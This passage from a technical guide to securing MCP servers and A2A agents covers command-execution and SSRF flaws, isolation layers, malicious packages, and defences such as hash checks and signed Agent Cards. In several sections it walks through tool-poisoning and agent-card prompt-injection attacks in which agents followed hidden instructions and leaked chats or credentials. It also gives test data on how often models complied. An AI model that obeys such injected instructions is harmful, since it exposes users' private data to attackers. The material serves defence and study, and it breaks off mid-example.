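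OX's table of ten products lists three as patched: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. For the others, OX advises operators to keep user input away from the configuration or disable the product until a fix exists. It also recommends running MCP services in a sandbox.

OX's headline figures are harder to interpret. It counts more than 150 million downloads of affected software, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. But a program that always starts the same command does not expose its users in this way, however many people download it.

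### Whether stdio itself is at fault

OX attributes all these cases to a single flaw in MCP's official development kits, which run whatever command they receive. According to OX, Anthropic declined to change this, saying that the behaviour was by design and that developers were responsible for checking the input. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic's only apparent response was to change its security guidance, which now advises using the adapters "with caution".

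The MCP project's security policy supports Anthropic's position, though it does not mention OX. It states that a client and a local server are not protected from each other, because running a malicious server already means running the attacker's code. It also states that the "stdio transport is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, adds that developer tools have worked this way for years. Jupyter, a program for data analysis, starts processes from commands in JSON files, as do many code editors and package managers. Hirschberg, whose company sells software that detects attacks on running systems, accepts that the individual products had bugs but does not accept that they share a flaw specific to MCP.

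OX mainly argues that when dozens of teams make the same mistake, one safeguard in the official kits would protect more users than dozens of separate patches. Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw*, considers Anthropic's view defensible for a transport designed to start local programs, but says it makes safety depend entirely on the configuration and the host.

OX's proposed safeguards would each have helped in some cases:

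| Safeguard | Where it would help | Where it would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted programs | Blocks obviously dangerous commands | Flowise had such a list, and `npx` got around it |
| A fixed set of complete commands | Letta's users could choose only approved servers | Windsurf, if the agent could edit the set |
| A setting that developers must switch on before accepting commands from users | Makes risky code easy to find in a review | Developers who want the feature will switch it on |

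Hirschberg proposes that the host store a hash of each approved configuration and ask for approval again after any change. This would have helped in Windsurf, as long as the agent couldn't approve its own edit. It would do little for Letta, where the person giving approval could be the attacker.

The kits can't start a local server without running a command, so it's hard to call that ability a flaw. The faults lay in the products that let strangers choose the command. OX still has a reasonable case for safer defaults, since so many developers missed the danger. Hirschberg also concedes that agents have changed the problem. Such tools rely on a person reviewing a configuration file before the program runs it, but an agent can now write one in response to a sentence on a web page.

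### Server-side request forgery

In the other group of flaws, the attacker uses the server to reach the internal network without running code on it. Suppose the invoice server has a tool that downloads a delivery note from a web address. The firewall stops outsiders from opening the company's internal payroll page, but the invoice server is already behind the firewall. If someone gives the tool the payroll page's address, the server fetches the page and returns it. The address may come from a malicious user or from an injected instruction that the model has followed.

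Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed flaws of this type by October 2026: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported the flaws in all five cases.

The servers lacked different checks. JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of approved domains, but the other fetched any address. The bank had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so the bank's changes introduced the flaw. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform also fetched addresses that other parties supplied. Weaviate's fix restricted one module's settings to Google's hosts.

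Google's flaw is the best documented because Google published an advisory; most details of the other cases come from Mohiuddin. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and web services. The toolbox cleaned up the caller's input but then followed redirects without restriction and never checked the IP address it was connecting to. Google rated the severity 8.0 out of 10. Its fix lets operators allow or block ranges of IP addresses and guards against DNS rebinding.

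In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams that shared no code would keep making this mistake. The five cases fit that prediction, but a researcher looking for one kind of flaw will mostly find flaws of that kind.

### The metadata address, redirects and DNS rebinding

The most valuable target is often `169.254.169.254`. On the large cloud platforms, a program can query this address for information about its virtual machine, including temporary credentials for other cloud services. Outsiders normally can't use the address because it works only from inside the machine, but a server with an SSRF flaw can make the request for them and return the credentials.

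Cloud providers have made this harder. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure require a special header on such requests, and AWS lets customers require a separate token. A tool that can only fetch a plain web address would fail these checks, but one that lets the caller choose the headers and method might pass. Many internal services have no such protection.

Blocking the metadata address in the tool's input is not enough. An attacker can hide the real destination in two other ways:

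| Method | What the server checks | Where it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | `169.254.169.254` | Nowhere, because the check blocks it |
| Redirect | `files.example.com`, a public address | `files.example.com`, which redirects it to `169.254.169.254` |
| DNS rebinding | `files.example.com`, which resolves to a public address | `files.example.com`, which now resolves to `10.0.0.12` |

DNS is the system that translates names into IP addresses. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls the answers for a domain and changes them between the check and the connection. To prevent this, the server has to connect to the exact IP address it has checked, and repeat the check after every redirect:

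```text
for each address, up to three redirects:
    require https
    look up the IP address once
    stop if it is private, local or a metadata address
    connect to that IP address without a second lookup
    if the reply is a redirect, start again with the new address
    otherwise return the reply
```

MCP's guidance advises developers not to write the IP check themselves, because the same address can be written in several ways and homemade checks often miss some of them. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, supports this advice. It describes an SSRF flaw in a server that only fetches web pages. The server checked web addresses and the IP addresses behind them, but the flaw was in those two checks. It is rated 9.2, and there are no known attacks.

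DNS rebinding can also target a program that listens on the user's own machine. After the user opens the attacker's page, the attacker changes the domain's IP address to that of the local machine. The browser then treats the local program as part of the same website, so the page can send it requests and read the replies. Lumelsky showed that this worked against MCP Inspector too. The request still carries the attacker's domain name in its `Host` header, so a local server can detect the attack by checking that header.

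Google's toolbox also had this type of flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), Google had added settings for permitted hosts and websites, but the code for MCP's oldest transport still allowed any website to read the replies through a browser. Operators should switch off old transports they no longer need.

### The same risk in OAuth discovery

An MCP client can also make forged requests, because an unfamiliar server supplies the addresses the client contacts during OAuth discovery and login. If a malicious server gives an internal address as the token endpoint, the client may send a `POST` request there, which can change data in an internal service as well as read it. Even an error message can reveal to the attacker which internal addresses exist.

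The risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF) is greatest for clients that run in a data centre, close to internal services. The Model Context Protocol requires these clients to consider SSRF, and recommends using HTTPS, blocking private address ranges and checking redirects. An authorization server needs the same protection when it fetches a Client ID Metadata Document, because an unknown client supplies the document's URL.

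Blocking private addresses also blocks a company's login server if that server has a private address. The company then needs an exception for that server alone, because allowing the whole internal network would bring the flaw back.

### Layers of isolation

All these flaws have patches or known fixes, but an operator can't install a patch before someone finds the flaw. Isolation can limit the damage in the meantime. The following table assumes that an attacker has already exploited an MCP server:

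| Layer | Contains an unwanted command? | Contains SSRF? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account with access to few files | Partly | No | No loss of speed, but someone must manage file permissions |
| Container, which gives the program its own view of files and processes | Mostly | No | Under a second to start, plus the work of packaging each server |
| System-call filter, which limits what the program can ask of the operating system | Partly | No | Little loss of speed, but updates to the server can break it |
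| Micro-virtual machine, a small virtual computer with its own operating system kernel | Yes, apart from network access | No | More memory and a slower start |
| Read-only file system | Prevents lasting changes | No | The server needs a temporary folder, and updates require a rebuild |
| Secrets held outside the process | Prevents theft of the secrets | Partly | Another service to run, and changes to the server's code |
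| Egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program can contact | Limits theft of data | Yes, if it checks the final IP address | A list of addresses to maintain |

Most of these layers do not protect against SSRF, because the server makes the forged request itself, over a connection it is allowed to use. Running Google's toolbox in a well-built container would not have reduced its exposure to SSRF. Organisations that rely on containers alone for isolation are therefore protected against only one of the two flaws.

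**Accounts and containers.** Running MCP Inspector under a different account from the one that owned the developer's keys would have kept the attacker away from them. A container goes further by hiding the rest of the machine. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. More often, the operator weakens this isolation by giving the container access to the user's whole home folder when a tool needs only one file.

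**System-call filters.** A program makes a system call whenever it asks the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. A filter that blocks some of these calls could have prevented a compromised server from starting a command interpreter. Filters are less useful for servers that need to start other programs, such as those that run tests. The standard Linux filter can block all network use but can't allow some addresses and block others.

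**Micro-virtual machines** suit platforms on which strangers run code, because an attacker would have to break out of a separate kernel. Amazon's Firecracker can start one in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory for each. If a platform gives every customer a separate machine, a customer who exploits a flaw like Letta's can run commands only on the machine that holds their own data.

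**Read-only files.** Windsurf's agent could not have added a server without write access to the MCP configuration file. Any host can easily make its own settings read-only, but this does not stop a program from reading files or sending them elsewhere.

mcp-remote shows why sandboxing local tools can be awkward. It has to open a browser, which means starting a program outside its own sandbox. The safest arrangement is a small helper outside the sandbox that accepts only `https` addresses and can do nothing else.

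### Secrets outside the process

An operator can keep keys out of a server's environment by using a broker, a separate program that holds the keys. The invoice server sends its request to the broker without a key. The broker checks the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the accounting service.

An attacker who takes over the invoice server can still send requests through the broker, but only those the broker permits, and only until someone shuts the server down. The attacker can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The model never sees the key either, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

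A broker helps less against SSRF. It keeps keys out of the server, but an attacker may still be able to get credentials from the cloud platform's metadata address. The operator should give the virtual machine a cloud identity with only the permissions the server needs, which limits what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. This does not protect internal services that accept every request from inside the network.

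### Egress control

An egress proxy checks each outgoing connection against a list of rules. The invoice server might need only two destinations, the accounting service and the login server. If the proxy blocks every other address, a forged request to the payroll page or the metadata address fails, even if the developer forgot to check the tool's input. An attacker who runs a command on the server also can't use it to download more malware or send files to an unknown address.

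The server must be able to make connections only through the proxy, so the network itself should block any that bypass it. Otherwise, a program could avoid the proxy's rules by connecting directly.

A server that reads arbitrary web pages can't be restricted to a short list of destinations. Its operator can still block all internal addresses, which limits SSRF but leaves the attacker free to send data to the public internet. Such a server should hold no private data of its own. Attackers can also send stolen data through permitted destinations. In the GitHub demonstration, the data left through GitHub, which any rule for that agent would have allowed.

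The case for designing isolation in from the start is strongest for secrets and shared platforms. After launch, moving secrets into a broker or separating customers whose commands already run on the same machine is harder than adding a proxy or a container. Egress rules are also worth writing early, because they're easy to write while a server has only a few destinations and nobody depends on others.

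### A documented example: Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code combines several of these layers. In the design Anthropic described in October 2025, the operating system's sandboxing features restrict which folders a command, and any program it starts, can change. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy permits approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

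Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A hijacked agent could send out the user's keys if its network access were not limited, and without file limits it could alter something outside the sandbox to gain that access.

The cloud version also keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. The agent gets only a limited credential, which it uses to connect to a broker. When the agent uploads code, the broker checks that the code is going to the permitted branch of the project, then adds the real GitHub token.

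In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing also reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. With fewer prompts, users may read each one more carefully, though the figure doesn't measure that.

The local sandbox was built for shell commands, so an MCP server that the user adds needs its own. Anthropic published the sandbox software so that developers could run other programs inside it.

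### Testing the limits

Isolation depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. In several 2026 security tests, a misconfigured network connection let agents that should have been confined to a simulation reach real organisations' systems.

An operator can check the limits before launch by running a harmless test program in place of the MCP server, with the same account, sandbox and network. The program tries to read a dummy key in the user's home folder, change the host's configuration file, contact the metadata address and open an internal page. It then tries a public address that isn't on the list, once through the proxy and once directly. It should also try to follow a redirect from a permitted site to an internal address, since a proxy that checks only the first address will let it through. Every attempt should fail, and the operator should repeat the test whenever the network or the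 sandbox changes.

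## Server origin: changed packages and altered tool descriptions

Isolation limits what a server can reach, but a hostile server can still do harm using only the access its job requires. An email server, for example, has to handle the text of outgoing messages and send them to outside addresses. In September 2025, a malicious server used this access to copy its users' email.

### postmark-mcp: one added line

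Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their software. Postmark offered an MCP server as source code on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. A developer using the name phanpak copied the code and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 two days later. The 15 earlier versions had worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy (BCC) of every email to an outside address. The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed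 the next day.

Nobody knows how many emails leaked. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643, including the harmless versions. Koi guessed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which would mean 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, they would have leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi also warned that such a tool can be harmless for months before it turns malicious, but this one was harmless for only two days.

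The controls from earlier sections would have done little to stop the copying. A user who checked each tool call would have seen only the intended recipient, because the server added the second one after it received the call. Egress rules would have allowed the copies because they left through the same email service as the originals. After Koi contacted the developer, phanpak deleted the package from npm, but it remained on machines that already had it. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

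### WhatsApp: a description that changed after approval

A hostile server can also steal data that never passes through it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an agent in the code editor Cursor connected to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a single tool that returned a fact of the day.

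When the server first started, it described the tool as a way to get a random fact, and the user approved the tool. On the second launch, the server kept the tool's name but sent a longer description, with instructions for the model to send any WhatsApp message to a different phone number and include the user's earlier chats. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent followed those instructions and sent the chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp itself.

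Cursor asked the user to confirm the message. Its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a very short text. The stolen chats were further to the right on the same line, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

In August 2026 the same trick appeared outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that offered to format and summarise text. After three tool calls, it changed its tool descriptions to direct the agent towards SSH keys, cloud credentials and similar files. A reviewer who tried the server once or twice would have found nothing wrong. One GitHub account tried to spread it through 23 pull requests to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel checked.

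### How tool poisoning works

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's name, description or input schema. In the WhatsApp demonstration, it worked in four steps:

1. The host asked both servers for their tools and gave the model all the descriptions together.
2. The user asked the agent to send a message. The model read the descriptions to decide which tool to use, including the one for the fact-of-the-day tool.
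3. The model followed the instruction in that description and proposed a call to the trusted server's `send_message` tool, with the attacker's number and the old chats as arguments.
4. The host sent the call, and the trusted server carried it out.

The agent never called the hostile tool. The attack needs only the tool's description, which reaches the model before any call. Invariant Labs notes that sandboxing the hostile server would therefore not help. It would help to disconnect the server or to hide its tools from the model during tasks that don't need them.

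A hostile server can also copy another tool's name. Suppose the trusted email server and a hostile one both offer `send_email`. If the host identifies tools by name alone, it may keep only one of them, and the user's emails may go to the hostile server. A host can avoid this by rejecting duplicate names or by adding a server label to each name, such as `postmark.send_email`. The host must choose the label, because a hostile server can claim any name. Labels ensure that each call goes to the server the model chose, but a hostile tool description can still lead the model to choose the wrong one.

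### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the most recent large test, run from 22 to 24 July 2026. It covered 9,720 combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. The set-ups were 11 frameworks (software kits for building agents) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. In each combination, the agent had a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a hostile server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was harmless.

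The attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the combinations that produced a result, but the rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
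| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 of 533 | 29.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The 2,113 attacks counted as successful varied in severity. In 255, the secret reached the researchers' test server, and another 487 contacted that server without the secret. In most of the rest, the agent called a tool on the hostile server that recorded the call but sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received whatever that call contained.

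The framework made much less difference than the model. None of the frameworks checked descriptions for hostile text, and attacks succeeded between 23 and 26 percent of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which 14 of the scenarios relied on. AG2's rate was 4.6 percent, but Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating it as a safer choice, because its models still proposed the harmful calls and AG2 rarely completed them.

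A low score is a reason to prefer a model, but not to skip the other controls. All the scenarios used published techniques or variations on them, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 also identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the call.

MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, had 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the 20 agent set-ups tested on MCPTox generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. The highest attack success rate was 72.8 percent, though MCPTox counted calls that the model proposed, whether or not they ran. The link between capability and vulnerability no longer holds in general. In the 2026 test, attack success rates were below 2 percent for Anthropic's three newest models and reached 12 to 15 percent for its older ones,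 but the rate for Mistral Large 3 was twice its predecessor's.

### Approved lists and pinned versions

An approved list of servers that employees may connect is useful only if it identifies each server's exact package and publisher. An entry listed only as "Postmark" would have let in the fake. The same problem recurred in June 2026, when OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a malicious package called `mcp-server-postgres`. The official server for the Postgres database has a similar name that starts with its publisher's prefix. The malicious package ran its code during installation, before any host could inspect its tools.

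Pinning a version means installing one chosen release and refusing automatic updates. Pinning `postmark-mcp` at 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code, but a team that first installed the package on 18 September and pinned the latest version would have pinned the malicious one.

Waiting two weeks before adopting a release would have worked better here. It would have kept the malicious version out, because Koi published its report eight days after that version appeared. Urgent security fixes, such as the one for mcp-remote, need an exception, and the delay works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime.

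A remote server has no package for the client to pin, since its operator can replace the code at any time. The client can still pin the server's address and check its tool definitions.

### A hash check on the fact-of-the-day tool

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length value, and changing even one character produces a different value. When the user approves a tool, the host can store the hash of its definition and compare it with later versions. For the WhatsApp demonstration, the approved definition might have been:

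```json
{
  "name": "get_fact_of_the_day",
  "description": "Get a random fact of the day.",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
}
```

On the second launch, the server returns this instead:

```json
{
  "name": "get_fact_of_the_day",
  "description": "Get a random fact of the day. [Instructions about send_message]",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object", "properties": {} }
}
```

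The host runs the following check before it gives the model any of the new text:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

if fingerprint(tool_now) != fingerprint(tool_at_approval):
    withhold(tool_now)
    ask_for_approval(tool_at_approval, tool_now)
```

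Sorting the keys prevents a false alarm when a server lists the same fields in a different order. In this example, the name and schema match but the description doesn't, so the two hashes differ. The host withholds the tool and shows a reviewer both versions, so the model never receives the instructions about `send_message`. The WhatsApp server keeps working.

The host has to repeat the check whenever it receives a tool list, because a server can change its tool descriptions during a session, as Deadbugz did. Deadbugz also put its instructions in prompts, the ready-made texts that an MCP server can offer, so the host should hash those too.

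The hash must cover the whole tool definition. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, tested mcp-scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs that hashed only the description. The scanner gave no warning when they left a file-reading tool's description unchanged but added a `webhookUrl` argument, which could send data to an outside address.

Package pins and definition hashes catch different changes:

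| Change | Pinned package | Hash of description | Hash of full definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update to `postmark-mcp` adds a hidden recipient | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The WhatsApp attacker's server changes its description on second launch | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| An update adds a `webhookUrl` argument | Stops it | Misses it | Catches it |
| A remote server starts copying data, with the same definition | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

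The pin fails in the second row because the attacker's code contained both descriptions from the start.

### The cost of asking again

Legitimate servers also change their tools. Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public servers, published over 21 months. Asking for approval after every change to an existing tool would have produced 2,004 requests, of which 807 concerned only a description or title. Users who face this many requests are likely to approve them without reading them.

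Under the researchers' own rule, a new input schema triggers a request only when it might allow the agent to do more than before. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, triggers one because it let the agent choose which command interpreter to use. Every old call still worked, but a policy written for one interpreter no longer controlled what might run. Changes that only narrow a tool trigger no request. The rule cut the total to 645 requests.

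However, the rule ignores description changes, so it would have automatically approved the WhatsApp attacker's new text. It can reduce schema review work, but descriptions need a separate check. An organisation could instead have one team review each change and share the decision with everyone, so that 500 employees don't face the same question. A shared record also helps catch a server that sends a hostile description only to selected users.

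Automatic scanning can't replace the reviewer. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool on the same server. Attack text written in another language or as a company policy could get past it.

Organisations can't assume that their software will request new approval when a tool changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products on 30 September 2026 and could determine the behaviour of six. None of the six requested new approval when a tool's schema widened. Visual Studio Code, for instance, links its approvals to the tool's name. Vercel's AI kit can detect changes, but only if the developer switches this on.

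Vendors disagree about who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the protection against changed tools is "host-side review of tool calls". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers' answer is weak in the WhatsApp case, where the user reviewed a call whose harmful part was off-screen. Microsoft's answer is reasonable for a server that the operator has vetted, but vetting at installation does not catch a description that changes later.

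### Registries and signed packages

A registry listing is poor evidence that a server is safe or unchanged. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined servers with more than one version in an MCP registry. Of these, 40.6 percent had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, and 4.2 percent had moved to a different host under the same identifier. The registry had no way to tell existing clients about the move, and it didn't keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody could use it to detect a changed description. The study recommends that clients record the server's host and the hash of its package at first use and alert the user to any difference.

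A signature on a package proves who signed it, and a provenance record shows which source code and build system produced it, but neither shows that the code is harmless. Phanpak could have validly signed the fake Postmark package under the name phanpak. Signing would have helped only if the installer had required Postmark's signature.

A package signed by the right party may still be malicious. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* describes malware that spread through npm and the Python registry in April and May 2026. The malware stole credentials from software projects' build systems and published malicious updates with valid provenance records.

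### Attested admission

Package signatures don't cover a remote server, because the client never receives its code. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes that the server publish a signed document at a fixed address, much as an A2A agent can publish a signed Agent Card. The document gives the server's identity and version, and the most sensitive class of data the server may handle.

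Before the first tool call, the host checks this document against a list of signing keys that the organisation has chosen. The signature must be valid, and the organisation must have authorised the signer to vouch for that class of data. If the document names particular hosts, the server must be on one of them. A server without an approved signature fails the check, even if it has a genuine web certificate.

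The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, because admitting a server doesn't approve all its tools. The host refuses calls to tools not on the list before it contacts the server.

Metere had a language model try to defeat both checks. The host rejected all 27,025 distinct tool names that the model invented, because it accepts only exact matches, and all 14,378 forged documents, because the model had no key to sign them. This is good evidence that the program works as designed, but little evidence that an admitted server is safe.

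The signed document doesn't include tool descriptions. If the organisation had admitted the WhatsApp attacker's server, the server's new tool description would have passed, because `send_message` was a permitted tool on the other server. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor, which can store each tool's definition under the server's verified identity. This approach combines admission with a hash check.

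Public servers don't yet publish these documents. For Google's Gmail server, Metere's software uses a locally signed configuration file that names the server and its permitted tools. An organisation can do the same without waiting for a standard, although each host then needs its own format.

### Hostile behaviour behind an unchanged definition

A hash check treats the approved definition as correct, so it can't detect a server that was already hostile when the user approved it. Kaspersky built such a server for a laboratory test. It advertised useful tools for developers, but when first called, it secretly collected credential files and sent them out. Its output looked convincing, and such a server might also do the job it advertises.

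To catch this, a reviewer has to examine what the server does. One test email through version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` would have exposed the hidden recipient, if the reviewer had compared the tool call with the email service's log. Such a test should use dummy accounts and files and make many more calls than the three that Deadbugz waited for. It still can't rule out a server that waits longer or attacks only certain users.

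The reviewer can also save the server's responses to a fixed set of queries, then repeat the queries later and compare the results. *ProbeID* (2026) used this method on 16 servers and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed even though no recorded server version had. In a simulated attack, the check reduced corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. Some of the changes it detects are harmless, such as a weather tool returning a new forecast the next day.

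None of these checks helps when a trusted server returns malicious text from a third party. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs used only the trusted server and sent the user a message containing an injected instruction. The agent read the message while listing recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. Invariant Labs found this attack harder than poisoning a tool description, and suggested that models may be less likely to follow instructions in tool results. The server's code, version and tool definitions were what the user had approved, so the defence has to limit what the agent may send and to whom.

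## Authentication and delegation between A2A agents

A2A hides a remote agent's model, tools and instructions, so a company can't inspect another company's agent, pin its version or run it in a sandbox, as it often can with an MCP server. The company has to protect itself by checking who operates the agent and by limiting the data it shares and the permissions it grants.

The invoice dispute with Harlow Paper requires each of these controls. An employee's desktop assistant has found two charges for one delivery and asks the supplier's billing agent for a correction. The billing agent requests the buyer's receipt for the goods and brings in a third agent, which belongs to the haulage company that made the delivery.

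The A2A Protocol treats agents as ordinary business applications and secures them with established web standards. It therefore specifies fewer details than MCP does, and the companies involved have to agree on the rest.

### Finding and reading the Agent Card

Every agent that accepts A2A tasks must make an Agent Card available, but the protocol leaves open how clients find it. The assistant can fetch the card from the fixed path on Harlow Paper's domain, look it up in a registry, or use an address that an administrator has configured. A configured address is safest for a known supplier, because an open registry may also list an impostor with a similar name. A shortened card might look like this:

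```json
{
  "name": "Harlow Paper Billing",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "https://agents.harlowpaper.example/a2a/v1",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "partnerCertificate": { "mtlsSecurityScheme": {} }
  },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "correct-invoice",
    "name": "Correct an invoice",
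    "description": "Checks a disputed charge and issues a correction.",
    "tags": ["billing"]
  }],
  "signatures": [{
    "protected": "[encoded header with the algorithm and key name]",
    "signature": "[encoded signature]"
  }]
}
```

The card can also set stricter login requirements for individual skills. An agent that doesn't want to publish all its skills can offer a longer card, which it must show only to authenticated callers.

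*Card Signing*, part of the AG2 agent framework's documentation, notes that the client fetches the agent card before it has any reason to trust it. Someone who alters the card can redirect the client's calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement.

### What a signature on the card proves

A2A makes signing Agent Cards optional but recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Signatures use the JSON Web Signature format (RFC 7515). Harlow Paper signs its card with a private key, and clients check the signature with the matching public key.

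Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, and a signature made on one version would fail on the other. Both sides must therefore convert the card to canonical JSON (RFC 8785) first:

```text
As published:  { "version": "2.3.0", "name": "Harlow Paper Billing" }
Canonical:     {"name":"Harlow Paper Billing","version":"2.3.0"}
```

To verify the signature, the assistant takes these steps:

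1. It reads the signature's header, which names the algorithm and the key.
2. It gets the public key from its own store of trusted keys, or from a web address in the header's `jku` field.
3. It removes the `signatures` field and certain fields that hold only default values.
4. It converts the remaining card to canonical JSON and checks the signature against it.

A genuine signature can fail verification in the third step if the client's software adds a field that the published card omits, such as `"streaming": false`, because the addition changes the canonical text. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's Python development kit includes functions for signing and verifying, so developers who use it don't need to write this code.

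An attacker can exploit the second step by creating a key, signing a false card and putting the address of their own public key in the header. The signature will be valid, and A2A does not require the key's address to match the company named in the card. The assistant should accept only keys that Harlow Paper supplied in advance or publishes on its own domain.

| Question about the card | Does a valid signature settle it? | What else the client needs |
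|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered it since signing? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did Harlow Paper sign it? | Only if the key is Harlow Paper's | A trusted source for the key |
| Is it the current version? | No | A fresh copy over HTTPS, and a check that the key is still valid |
| Can the agent do what the card lists? | No | A trial task or a contract |
| Is the text safe to give to a model? | No | The same caution as with MCP tool descriptions |
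| Will the agent behave honestly? | No | Limits on the data and rights it receives |

A2A offers no way to verify the skills listed on an agent's card. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, notes that they are just text written by the agent's operator. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious agent's card can also contain instructions for the model that reads it. This is the A2A counterpart of MCP tool poisoning. A signature doesn't prevent it because the attacker can sign the card. The host can avoid much of the danger by choosing the remote agent in ordinary code and keeping the card's descriptions out of the model's context.

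Since unsigned cards are valid, an attacker who can alter a card can delete its signature. The assistant needs a local record that Harlow Paper signs its cards, and a rule to refuse any that arrive unsigned.

### Choosing an authentication method

The card lists the methods that Harlow Paper accepts. A2A supports five kinds and does not rank them:

| Method | What the assistant presents | Main drawback |
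|---|---|---|
| API key | A fixed secret | It works for anyone who copies it, often for months |
| HTTP authentication | A password or token in a standard header | Its safety depends on how long the credential lasts |
| OAuth 2.0 | An access token, usually short-lived and with scopes | The assistant has to be known to the supplier's authorization server |
| OpenID Connect | A token from a login provider | Both companies have to trust the provider |
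| Mutual TLS | A certificate and proof that it holds the matching private key | Someone has to issue, renew and revoke certificates |

Production systems must use encrypted connections, and the server must authenticate every request. A2A only recommends that the client check the server's TLS certificate. Organisations should make this check mandatory, because a client that skips it may send its credentials to an impostor.

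A2A leaves companies to arrange how an agent obtains its credentials. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, an open project for agent infrastructure, explains that with ordinary OAuth, someone has to register each agent at each partner's authorization server, exchange a secret and manage it afterwards. A company with 10 agents and 20 suppliers could need 200 registrations. Client ID Metadata Documents, which MCP already recommends, would avoid most of this work.

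### Sending the task

The assistant sends its request with `SendMessage`. The main parts are:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-501",
    "parts": [{
      "text": "Invoice 2207 charges twice for delivery 5518. Please correct it."
    }]
  },
  "configuration": {
    "returnImmediately": true,
    "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
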